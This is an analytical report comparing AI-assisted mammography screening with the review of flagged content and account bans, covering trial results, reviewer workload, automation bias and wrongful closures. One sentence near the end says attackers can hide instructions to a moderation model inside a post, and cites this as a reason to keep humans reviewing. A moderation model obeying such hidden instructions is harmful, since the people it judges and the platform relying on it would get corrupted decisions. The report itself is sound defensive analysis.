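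Context may have misled the arbitrators too. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI group. Readers reported that the earlier mammograms had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the 93 cases. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but it may be a slow-growing cancer.

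Human review was not perfectly repeatable either. The original human process caught 352 cancers at screening, but when the new arbitrators decided the disputed cases from the human pair, they dismissed about 26 of them. The new arbitrators may have been less cautious because they knew their decisions would not affect a patient. However, a different panel might also reach different decisions in ordinary practice.

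Replacing one reader with AI cut initial readings by 46%, after allowing for images that the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall, and by 142% at the center that arbitrated only disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a larger study of the same approach, found a 60% increase in arbitrations. Some services let specially trained radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so replacing a reader can save radiographers time while overloading the staff who arbitrate.

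When the researchers ran the AI on current cases at 12 London sites, its recall rate exceeded the study's target in the first two weeks. O'Hare reports that the rate remained higher than the human readers' even after the researchers adjusted the criteria. A threshold that works on old images may need correction on new ones.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on dividing this work between machines and people comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. About 90% of the mammograms needed only one reader.

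*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, which also included interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

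| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of recall | 30% | 26% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

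Screening in the AI-supported group found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in this group, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and it did.

A radiologist looked at every picture. The AI determined how much human attention each one received, but it never recalled a woman by itself. The trial therefore supports using AI to direct reviewers' time, but it does not show that AI could make the final decision. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks, so their judgments were not independent of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In MASAI, any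 such effect was too small to cancel out the benefits.

The importance of the 76 additional cancers is less certain. If all of them would have caused symptoms before the next screen, the AI-supported group would have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but the rates imply a difference of only about 11. Most of the others would have been found later or never. If none of the 76 would ever have caused harm, excluding them would reduce the sensitivity of AI-supported reading from 80.5% to about 76%.

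In its July 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes the optimistic view because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial also found no increase in the least aggressive grade of in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. This makes it unlikely that all the additional cancers were harmless, but small tumors that have not spread are also the most likely to be harmless. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers, so the effect on both is unknown.

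A larger British trial, EDITH, began in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment is under way. The trial compares standard double reading with using AI either to replace the second reader or to sort images for one or two readers. In the sorting group, people always arbitrate cases with a very high AI score.

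The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), defines in advance a worthwhile improvement as at least one more cancer found per 1,000 women, and an acceptable increase in recalls as no more than two per 1,000. The researchers chose the recall limit with representatives of patients and the public, so people who might face false alarms had a say in it.

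*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious arrangement. Two human readers, and a third if they disagreed, made their decision without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's marks visible. This keeps the first human decision independent of the AI but saves no reading time.

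### The harms of follow-up

A false positive does harm even when the next test corrects it. In England, about 52,000 women in 2023–24 were recalled and turned out not to have cancer, about 2.7% of the women without cancer who attended. If that rate stayed the same and the errors were independent, a woman who attends all seven screens between 50 and 70 would have about a 17% chance of at least one such recall.

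Newman and Kohn list several studies of what happens after a positive result. Some women remained anxious after a false-positive mammogram, and a false positive for a thyroid disorder in newborns changed the relationship between parents and child. Steelworkers who learned they had high blood pressure missed more work. Their results were correct, and the label itself may have caused the harm.

Patients who receive a false positive can still be glad they were tested. In an American telephone survey that Newman and Kohn describe, 38% of respondents had had at least one false positive in screening. More than 40% of these people called the experience very scary or the scariest time of their lives, yet 98% were glad they had taken the test. Relief may explain part of this. The gynecologist George Sawaya compares the doctors in such cases to people who start a fire and are then thanked for putting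 it out. Patients' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a false alarm harmed them.

Follow-up tests also carry physical risks. In the German AI-supported group, nearly four in every 1,000 women had a biopsy that found no cancer. A stool test for bowel cancer is harmless, but the colonoscopy that follows a positive result occasionally punctures the bowel. These risks are a reason to use cheap, safe tests early and keep the riskier ones for people who still have a high probability of disease.

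Confirmation cannot prevent overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. A biopsy correctly shows cancer, so the case counts as a true positive, but the patient has surgery or other treatment without benefit. A British panel chaired by Michael Marmot estimated in 2012 that breast screening leads to about three overdiagnoses for each death it prevents, though other estimates vary widely.

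No pathologist can tell which of these patients did not need treatment. Researchers can only estimate their number, by following screened and unscreened groups for years and checking whether the unscreened group eventually has as many cancers. Newman and Kohn argue that the ideal trial of a screening program would compare total mortality in the two groups, because a program can make accurate diagnoses and still leave people no better off.

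## Second-stage review of flagged content and accounts

A company that followed the medical model would treat every flag as a screening result and impose no serious penalty until a second stage had confirmed it. Such a review needs five things:

1. New evidence. Someone collects facts that the detector did not have, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's own explanation.
2. An unprompted judgment. The reviewer knows which rule is at issue but decides before seeing the detector's score.
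3. A way to settle disagreement. A second reviewer independently checks any case that could lead to a serious penalty, and a third decides if the two disagree.
4. A time limit. If the deadline passes without a decision, temporary restrictions end or the case moves to the front of the queue.
5. An interim measure that the company can undo. It can hide a file during the review, for example, but not delete it.

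Reviewers also need to be able to answer "cannot tell". In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for this answer when language models moderate content. If the evidence is insufficient, the case goes to a senior reviewer, but if the rule is unclear, the company has to revise it, because another reviewer would have the same difficulty.

Google and Yubo already check the quality of their reviewers' decisions, according to the European Commission. The EU's first temporary scanning rules required human oversight and the correction of errors "without delay", a phrase that does not set a specific time limit.

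### Reviewer capacity

The number of reviewers a company needs on duty is:

reviewers = flags per day × minutes per flag / minutes each reviewer works per day

Suppose a service scans 100 million items a day, of which 200 are harmful. Its detector has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.02%, so it produces 180 correct flags and about 20,000 false ones. If each flag takes three minutes to review and each reviewer spends six hours a day on flags, the service needs 168 reviewers on duty every day. Since each reviewer works five days a week, it must employ at least 235.

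With a fixed staff, the same formula gives the limit on how much the detector may flag. The next table shows the limits for 100 reviewers on duty.

| Review | Minutes per flag | Flags per day | Highest flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick look at the item | 1 | 36,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| One reviewer with context | 3 | 12,000 | 1 in 8,300 |
| Two reviewers with context | 6 | 6,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
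| A search of the whole account | 30 | 1,200 | 1 in 83,000 |

A company that adds context or a second reader without hiring anyone must either raise its threshold and miss more harmful items or let the queue grow.

Review teams also need spare capacity. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Suppose a similar bug doubled a service's flags from 10,000 to 20,000 a day for a week, and its staff could handle 12,000 a day. The backlog would reach 56,000 cases. Once flags returned to normal, staff could clear 2,000 of those cases a day, which would take four weeks. Users flagged during those weeks would wait longer even though the detector was working properly again.

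### Why reviewers miss rare items

Fewer than 1% of the flags in this example are correct, and people tend to overlook what they rarely find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner simulated baggage screening. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers missed 30% of the 180 harmful items in the queue, they would dismiss 54, and the whole process would catch 63% of the harmful material instead of 90%.

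Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that when Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted mammograms with known results into ordinary clinical work, mammographers missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game studied by Mitroff and Biggs spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

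*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers could distinguish targets from non-targets about as well when targets were rare, but they required much more evidence before reporting one. This usually reduces both false alarms and correct detections, so the effect protects innocent users but lets more harm go undetected. The average shift in how much evidence observers required may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Few of the studies tested prevalences below 1%.

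The shift toward reporting fewer targets was larger when observers learned after every answer whether they had been right. Content reviewers seldom get this feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged items one at a time without feedback and shifted the other way, counting more things as members of a category as real members became rare. Judging a single flagged photograph resembles these tasks, whereas looking for one threat in a long chat log resembles baggage screening. Rarity could therefore make reviewers too strict with photographs and too lenient with chat logs.

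Innocent files are rare among hash matches. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 matches in 2024, so a reviewer might confirm nearly 200 in a row before seeing a false one. If reviewers missed false matches as often as Wolfe's observers missed rare targets, there were about 14 false matches in total, and reviewers wrongly confirmed four users' harmless files as abuse material.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including pairing observers and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these bursts also raised false alarms. But Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many misses disappeared when observers could correct their previous answer, which suggests that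 some errors come from responding too fast. An undo button would be a simple precaution. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Another remedy is to seed the queue with cases whose answers are known and tell reviewers afterward how they did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this helped, but mainly with the kind of target in the seeded cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading. Seeding also exposes reviewers to more harmful material. To make 10% of the example queue harmful, the company would have to add about 2,000 confirmed items a day, and its reviewers would see 12 times as much harmful material as before.

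### Deference to the first result

Reviewers can also trust the detector too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It adds that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. They caught 82% of misread digits but only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the rules for what counts as an emission to spot. Content review depends heavily on catching the second kind of error, such as when a detector correctly recognizes nudity but misses its medical purpose.

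In one experiment, people with a favorable view of AI missed more of its errors than skeptics did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, though it was only £0.75. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting the AI's, they rejected fewer of its figures, whether wrong or right. A company that makes reviewers write a justification only when they dismiss a flag should therefore expect them to confirm more flags. It could instead require a justification for both decisions. All participants saw the AI's suggestions, so the results do not show how well people would have done alone.

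Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts doing work that fitted their jobs. Moderators have training and responsibility, but they work quickly through long queues, so they probably fall somewhere between the crowd workers and the experts.

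Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations help when they make the AI's answer easy to check, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends automating easy cases and giving reviewers the model's reasons for hard ones. This could increase over-reliance, because the reasons in hard cases are often difficult to check.

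In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), users reporting illegal content used an interface that made them weigh the evidence. They followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, especially when the suggestion was nearly right. But the interface slowed them down when the AI was correct, and it did not reliably reduce excessive removals. A company might reserve such an interface for cases that could end in account closure.

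### Harm to reviewers

Reviewing flagged content can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. Much of the work goes to contractors abroad. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recalls that Meta's longtime partner in Kenya, Sama, became known as a "sweatshop" for its treatment of poorly paid staff. Heavy workloads also impair moderators' attention and judgment, according to *Power Echoes* (2026), so poor conditions harm users too.

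Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, write in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI could spare human reviewers the worst material. They also hope it will reduce false positives and give users better explanations.

### Language models as second readers

A 2024 Google study of language models included a trial of PaLM 2, an older Google model, on a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which were wrong. The researchers estimated that the model could remove 41.5% of the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations. At those rates, 585 of every 1,000 reports would reach a human reviewer and 95 of those would be correct, raising precision from 10% to 16%. About five of the 415 removed reports would be violations.

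Human raters had better precision and recall when they saw highlighted passages, but this is weaker evidence because Thomas and colleagues compared two weeks with highlighting to the two weeks before it, using only raters who had volunteered. They also warned that a model's help might bias raters toward agreeing with the model.

When the model and the original raters disagreed, neither was reliably right. The researchers reexamined 400 disputed decisions on four kinds of content. Depending on the kind, they sided with the rater in 43% to 52% of cases, sided with the model in 34% to 49%, and lacked the context to decide in 5% to 16%. The researchers were not trained policy reviewers, so these shares are rough, but the results support sending disagreements to a third reader rather than automatically accepting either decision.

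Thomas and colleagues also considered letting the model act alone on clear violations. In a test where half of the comments were violations, it could have acted on 61% of the hate speech at a threshold with 95% precision. If only one in ten comments were violations, as in the live queue, the same threshold would have a precision of about 69%.

Newer work tries to predict which of a model's decisions a person should check. Bachar and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to do this. With GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, their system sent 16% of decisions to people, compared with 37% for the best existing method, and identified mistakes more accurately. Results on videos in 12 languages were mixed. Step-by-step reasoning made the models more confident without making their confidence more reliable, so a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that a decision is right.

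Bachar and colleagues assumed that a human review costs about 64% as much as an undetected mistake, which they valued by the customers a company would lose. Wrongful account closures need a different figure. If reviewers always decide correctly, a case is worth reviewing when the chance that the automated decision is wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. If a wrongful closure costs 100 times as much as a review, every closure with more than a 1% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing.

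Meta has gone furthest in replacing human review. Language models now handle roughly half of the requests that used to go to its human moderators, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, its systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. On average, the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

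Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that enforcement precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. If human reviewers were wrong in 9 of every 100 removals, 13% fewer mistakes would leave about 8. According to Harrison Dupré, Meta staff told The Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams have only half their former staff. These accounts are consistent with Meta's averages, since a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more in particular languages.

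Meta's models learn from past human decisions, according to The Decoder. They may therefore repeat the reviewers' mistakes, which would make them less useful as an independent second check.

Suppose a person reviewing the example queue of 180 harmful and 20,000 harmless items confirms 80% of the harmful items and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, while a language model confirms 90% and 5%, respectively. These rates are invented, and the example assumes that the errors are independent.

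| Second stage | Harmful items confirmed | Harmless items confirmed | Cases people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 144 | 200 | 20,180 |
| Language model | 162 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Model, then a person for what it confirms | 130 | 10 | 1,162 |

Even careful reviewers working alone would penalize more innocent users than guilty ones. Having them check only the content the model flags misses somewhat more harm but produces far fewer false accusations, and it takes ten reviewers instead of 168. However, if the model also flagged half of the 200 harmless items that a reviewer would mistake for harmful, 100 innocent users would still receive penalties.

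The combination also gives reviewers a queue in which 14% of the items are harmful, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But it exposes each reviewer to more distressing material. Each of the ten reviewers would see about 17 harmful items a day, compared with about one for each of the 168 reviewers. The company would need to rotate staff and limit their hours, which would reduce the saving.

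### What carries over from medicine

The most useful principle from medicine is to confirm a result before taking serious action, using evidence whose errors have different causes. In content review, a message from a clinic or a login record is often better for this than another look at the same picture. Content review can also use graded responses, much as lung screening has an intermediate result between healthy and suspicious. For example, a company can limit one feature of an account while it investigates.

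Breast screening programs also check their negatives, by counting the cancers that appear between screens. No registry records the abuse that a company's reviewers dismissed, so the company has to audit a sample of its dismissed flags. In the combined system above, the model dismisses about 19,000 flags a day, of which 18 are harmful. Auditing 500 dismissed flags a day would find one missed case about every two days, which is enough to notice within a few months if the model became much worse.

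Some parts of the medical design do not transfer because offenders, unlike tumors, study the screening program. Thomas and colleagues warn that someone can hide instructions to the model in a post, or bury a short violation in a long harmless text. Hidden instructions do not work on a human reader, which is a reason to keep people in the process even if a model makes fewer mistakes on average.

Content review often has no definitive test comparable to a biopsy in medicine. A reviewer may be unable to determine a user's age or intention, even with all the data the company holds, and two competent reviewers may interpret the same joke differently. In such cases, adding reviewers produces a majority opinion, which is less conclusive than a diagnosis.

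Patients can usually decline medical screening, and those with a disease may benefit from treatment, whereas users whose private photographs are scanned may have had no real choice, and any benefit goes mainly to someone else, such as an abused child. Many patients are glad they were screened even after a false alarm, but a company cannot expect a wrongly accused parent to feel the same way. Monitoring for suicide risk is closer to medical screening because the person flagged may get help.

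Finally, a platform cannot safely wait three months to resolve an uncertain flag, as doctors usually can to see whether a lung nodule grows, because a child may be abused in the meantime. Meta's services sent more than 2.6 million reports of child exploitation to NCMEC in the last quarter of 2025, of which over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children. Some involved a child who appeared to be in imminent danger. At three minutes each, reading those 660,000 reports would take about 60 reviewers a day, and reading all 2.6 million about 236. There may have been more flags than reports, but a company of Meta's size can clearly afford a quick human check of the most urgent reports.

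### Action before review

An interim measure has to prevent harm that would occur during the review. The formula for setting thresholds applies here too, with the harm from waiting in a real case weighed against the harm from restricting an innocent user. The example queue has 111 false flags for every correct one, so the harm from waiting must be more than 111 times the harm from the restriction. Blocking one file from being sent for a few hours can meet this test, but closing an account usually can't, because the user loses access to email and family photographs.

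| Flag | Before review | Only after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A file matches a verified list of abuse material | Block the file from being shared | Police report and account closure |
| A classifier suspects new abuse material in private storage | Block sharing of that file only | Police report and account closure |
| An adult seems to be arranging to meet a child | Hold messages and review within minutes | Police report and account closure |
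| A user may be about to attempt suicide | Offer a crisis line and review at once | Contact with parents or emergency services |
| A user asks for help with a biological weapon | Withhold the answer | Account closure |
| A post may contain an insult | Nothing | Removal |

The third row is the hardest, because holding messages may alert the offender or cut off a frightened child. If a child seems to be in immediate danger and no reviewer can look in time, the company should report the case to the police before review and say that nobody has checked it. An old picture in private storage rarely justifies reporting before review, unless it suggests that the abuse is continuing.

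Urgent flags do not need a separate automatic penalty. Thomas and colleagues describe two ways to speed up such cases. The model can act without a person, or it can put the case at the front of the review queue. The second option keeps the human check and adds only a short delay, as long as the company always has reviewers on duty.

A measure that looks reversible may not be if the timing matters. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that in the fall of 2026 Meta's systems wrongly restricted the Brazilian president's campaign, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Florida Senate candidate. If Meta restores a candidate's page after the election, the candidate has still lost days of campaigning. Even temporary restrictions on political pages, shops and other accounts that people depend on daily have to be reviewed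 within hours.

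## Account termination and appeal

Restoring a wrongly removed post repairs most of the damage. Wrongly closing an account is harder to remedy, because the user may lose years of mail and photographs, and sometimes an income, before anyone corrects the mistake.

### From a flag to a closed account

Meta closes accounts in two ways, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). For most violations, the company removes the content and may add a strike to the account. The first strike usually brings only a warning. Later strikes bring increasing restrictions, and Meta closes the account when it reaches a limit. Strikes expire after a year, and severe violations have a separate limit. Meta also closes an account after a single violation that it considers egregious, such as child sexual exploitation content or a credible threat to kill someone.

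A strike system protects innocent users in the same way as Apple's threshold of 30 matches. Meta says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. Suppose the rate is 0.1%, every wrongful removal brings a strike, and a very active user publishes 3,000 harmless posts a year. That user would receive an average of three wrongful strikes a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one strike in a year is 95%, but the chance of at least ten is only about 0.1%. A rule that closes accounts after one violation therefore needs a far more accurate detector. Strikes protect users less when the errors have a common cause. For example, a detector may make the same mistake about ten of a photographer's artistic nudes.

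Meta often closes a user's other accounts too. *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (Muffett, 2025) reproduces a BBC report about David, a man from Aberdeen. Instagram suspended him in June 2025 for alleged child sexual exploitation, and he appealed the same day. Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts. Closing linked accounts stops offenders from carrying on under another name, but when the original decision is wrong, the user loses several accounts on no additional evidence.

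The grounds for closing an account have also widened. Since July 2025, Meta's rules have allowed it to disable accounts that like or save child abuse content (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). The earlier rules mentioned only restricting some features. A like is weaker evidence than an upload, since people can tap the button by accident or without looking closely.

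AI services ban some accounts for reasons unrelated to harmful content. Anthropic bans accounts for repeatedly violating its usage policy, but also for breaking its terms of service or signing up from a country it does not serve.

### What users lose

Oversight Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that account termination can deprive small business owners of their livelihood and other users of all their photos and past messages. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes the Dutch owner of a dress shop who had spent five years building its Instagram profile. She lost more than 5,000 followers at once, and lost clients as a result. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage-four lung cancer, lost access for 12 days to the private Facebook groups where patients advise one another on treatment.

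A chatbot account can hold work that exists nowhere else. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a student posting as Kanon0917 describes losing access to paper outlines, notes on experiments and the chatbot's analysis of research data after OpenAI closed the student's account.

### Why closure needs stronger evidence than removal

The formula for setting thresholds shows why a company should demand more evidence for a heavier penalty. Wrongly closing an account does much more harm than wrongly removing a post. Closing the account may also prevent less harm than it seems to, because removing the post has already prevented some of it. The following table uses invented values for harm, where one unit is the harm of wrongly removing a post. The middle column includes only the harm that milder steps would not have prevented.

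| Step | Harm if the user is innocent | Further harm prevented if the user is guilty | Required probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Suspend the account for a week | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Close the account permanently | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Delete the account's data | 50 | 0.1 | 99.8% |

The last row does not depend much on the exact numbers. Suspension already stops a user from posting or sending messages, so deleting their data adds almost no protection, but an innocent user loses that data forever. Appeals increase the difference in harm between suspension and deletion, because a successful appeal can end a wrongful suspension within two days but cannot bring back deleted photographs.

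Even with high precision, a large platform wrongly accuses many people. In July 2025 Meta announced that it had removed 635,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts over sexualized comments and imagery relating to children, the BBC reports. If 99% of these decisions were right, 6,350 people were wrongly accused. At 91%, the precision Meta reported for content enforcement on Facebook in mid-2026, the number would be about 57,000. Meta has good reason to be more careful with accounts than with posts, so the true error rate is probably lower, but the published precision figures do not cover account closures.

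### Wrongful bans at Meta

More than 500 people told the BBC in 2025 that Meta had wrongly banned them or closed their groups, many of them for alleged child sexual exploitation. Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas, never learned which post had broken the rules. She wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC asked its press office about her.

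A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May 2025 under the same policy. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the violation. At the end of July, Instagram apologized and restored the account, saying he had done nothing wrong. Meta banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions, this time from Facebook as well. He regained his Facebook account after two days but remained locked out of Instagram. He told the BBC that he felt isolated and worried that the police would come to his door.

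*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation with similar cases. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English from Portugal to nearly a million followers, received a notice in March 2026 that Meta would delete their accounts for fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. As in the North Rhine-Westphalia cases, the question was who controlled the account, which reviewers could not determine by looking at the material again.

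These cases are weak evidence of how common wrongful bans are, because reporters pick the ones that look most unjust and readers cannot check what the users posted. Meta acknowledged a fault that affected Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied a wider problem. Its spokesman told The New York Times that older tools, not the new AI systems, had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. The newer systems may therefore not be at fault, but this doesn't explain why the appeals failed. The repeated reversals after a journalist called are more informative, because Meta already held most of the evidence and had not used it.

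### Software faults at Discord and OpenAI

In July 2026 the chat platform Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned thousands of users. Many had posted pictures of grids, such as chessboards, spreadsheets and scenes from video games, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material, and it had falsely matched these pictures.

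GMX quotes Discord's explanation that a match should only pause a user's uploads while an employee looks at the picture. A bug turned the pause into a ban and kept the ban in place after reviewers had cleared the user. The bug had affected about 8,200 accounts since May, then another 200 in one weekend. Discord says it has restored them all, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that other users on X added a note disputing this.

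The bug also let outsiders see how many innocent people a matching system flags, which is rarely possible. On a service with more than 200 million monthly users, 8,400 wrongly flagged accounts in about two months is roughly 1 in 24,000. The true number was higher if the bug didn't affect every wrongly flagged account. Without the bug, these users would have noticed only a short pause, and nobody outside Discord would have counted them.

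*Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), from the outage tracker Pulsetic, dates a similar failure at OpenAI to June 5, 2026, and lists it as lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI wrote on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and that it was restoring them. The notice does not give the number of accounts affected or the cause, which may have been a detector or the software that acts on its flags.

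Some users lost access for much longer. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation, and OpenAI's support staff replied that a "known issue" had closed some accounts by mistake. Users reported a second wave on June 25 and 26. OpenAI's notice, *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), mentions only subscriptions, but a user in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* quotes an email in which OpenAI admitted closing the account incorrectly. Another user, in *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, received a standard rejection saying that the company would consider no further requests. Some of these users may have broken the rules, but a reviewer who assumes that every ban began with a real flag is likely to uphold one caused by a fault.

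A wrongful ban can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

| Cause | Example | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector error | A chessboard matches a listed picture | A person looking at the picture |
| Reviewer error | A moderator confirms Ryan's ban | A second, independent reviewer |
| Hijacked account | Hackers take over Rodney's accounts | Login records |
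| Software fault | Discord bans users its staff had cleared | A daily comparison of bans with review decisions |

Software faults can also keep accounts wrongly banned, and these faults are not predicted by Bayes' rule or prevented by raising a detector's threshold. They should be easier to undo than other mistakes, since the company's records can show which accounts were affected. Discord would have found its bug within days instead of two months if it had listed the accounts that were still banned after reviewers cleared them.

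### The Oversight Board's decision on account bans

On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on the permanent closure of an account. Meta had referred the case as a pilot. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that these were credible threats and that Meta was right to close the account.

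The case involved a missed detection as well as a severe penalty. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and the first of two internal reviews missed them. The Board objected that a target without such contacts would have had no recourse. It also thought the delay harmed the account's owner, since earlier penalties might have changed his behavior.

Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped it from broadcasting live. Live broadcasting is available only to users with more than 1,000 followers, and many of them never use it. Instagram has no temporary suspension for breaking its rules. The Board suggested blocking users from posting for a set period, which would match the penalty to the offense. For egregious violations with mitigating circumstances, it proposed a long suspension instead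 of a permanent ban.

It also found Meta's rules hard to follow. A 30-day restriction on creating content may follow five strikes according to one page, but ten according to another. When reviewers decide whether to close an account for one egregious violation, they weigh factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which are so broad that two reviewers could reach opposite results on the same facts.

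More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these reports anecdotal but concluded that an appeal is not effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. It wrote that users should be able to explain themselves in writing and that people should review unclear cases first.

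Because the case was a pilot, the decision contains principles for the industry but no formal recommendations, which Meta always answers publicly. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) reports that Meta promised a response in two months. The Board still cannot take ordinary users' appeals against account closures.

In March, Meta (2026) wrote that people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, and gave appeals against account closures as an example. This could mean that a person reads every appeal, or that people only design and check the system that decides them.

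### Anthropic's appeal figures

Anthropic (2026) reports that it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans between January and June 2026. The next table compares these figures with those for the previous half-year.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
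| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

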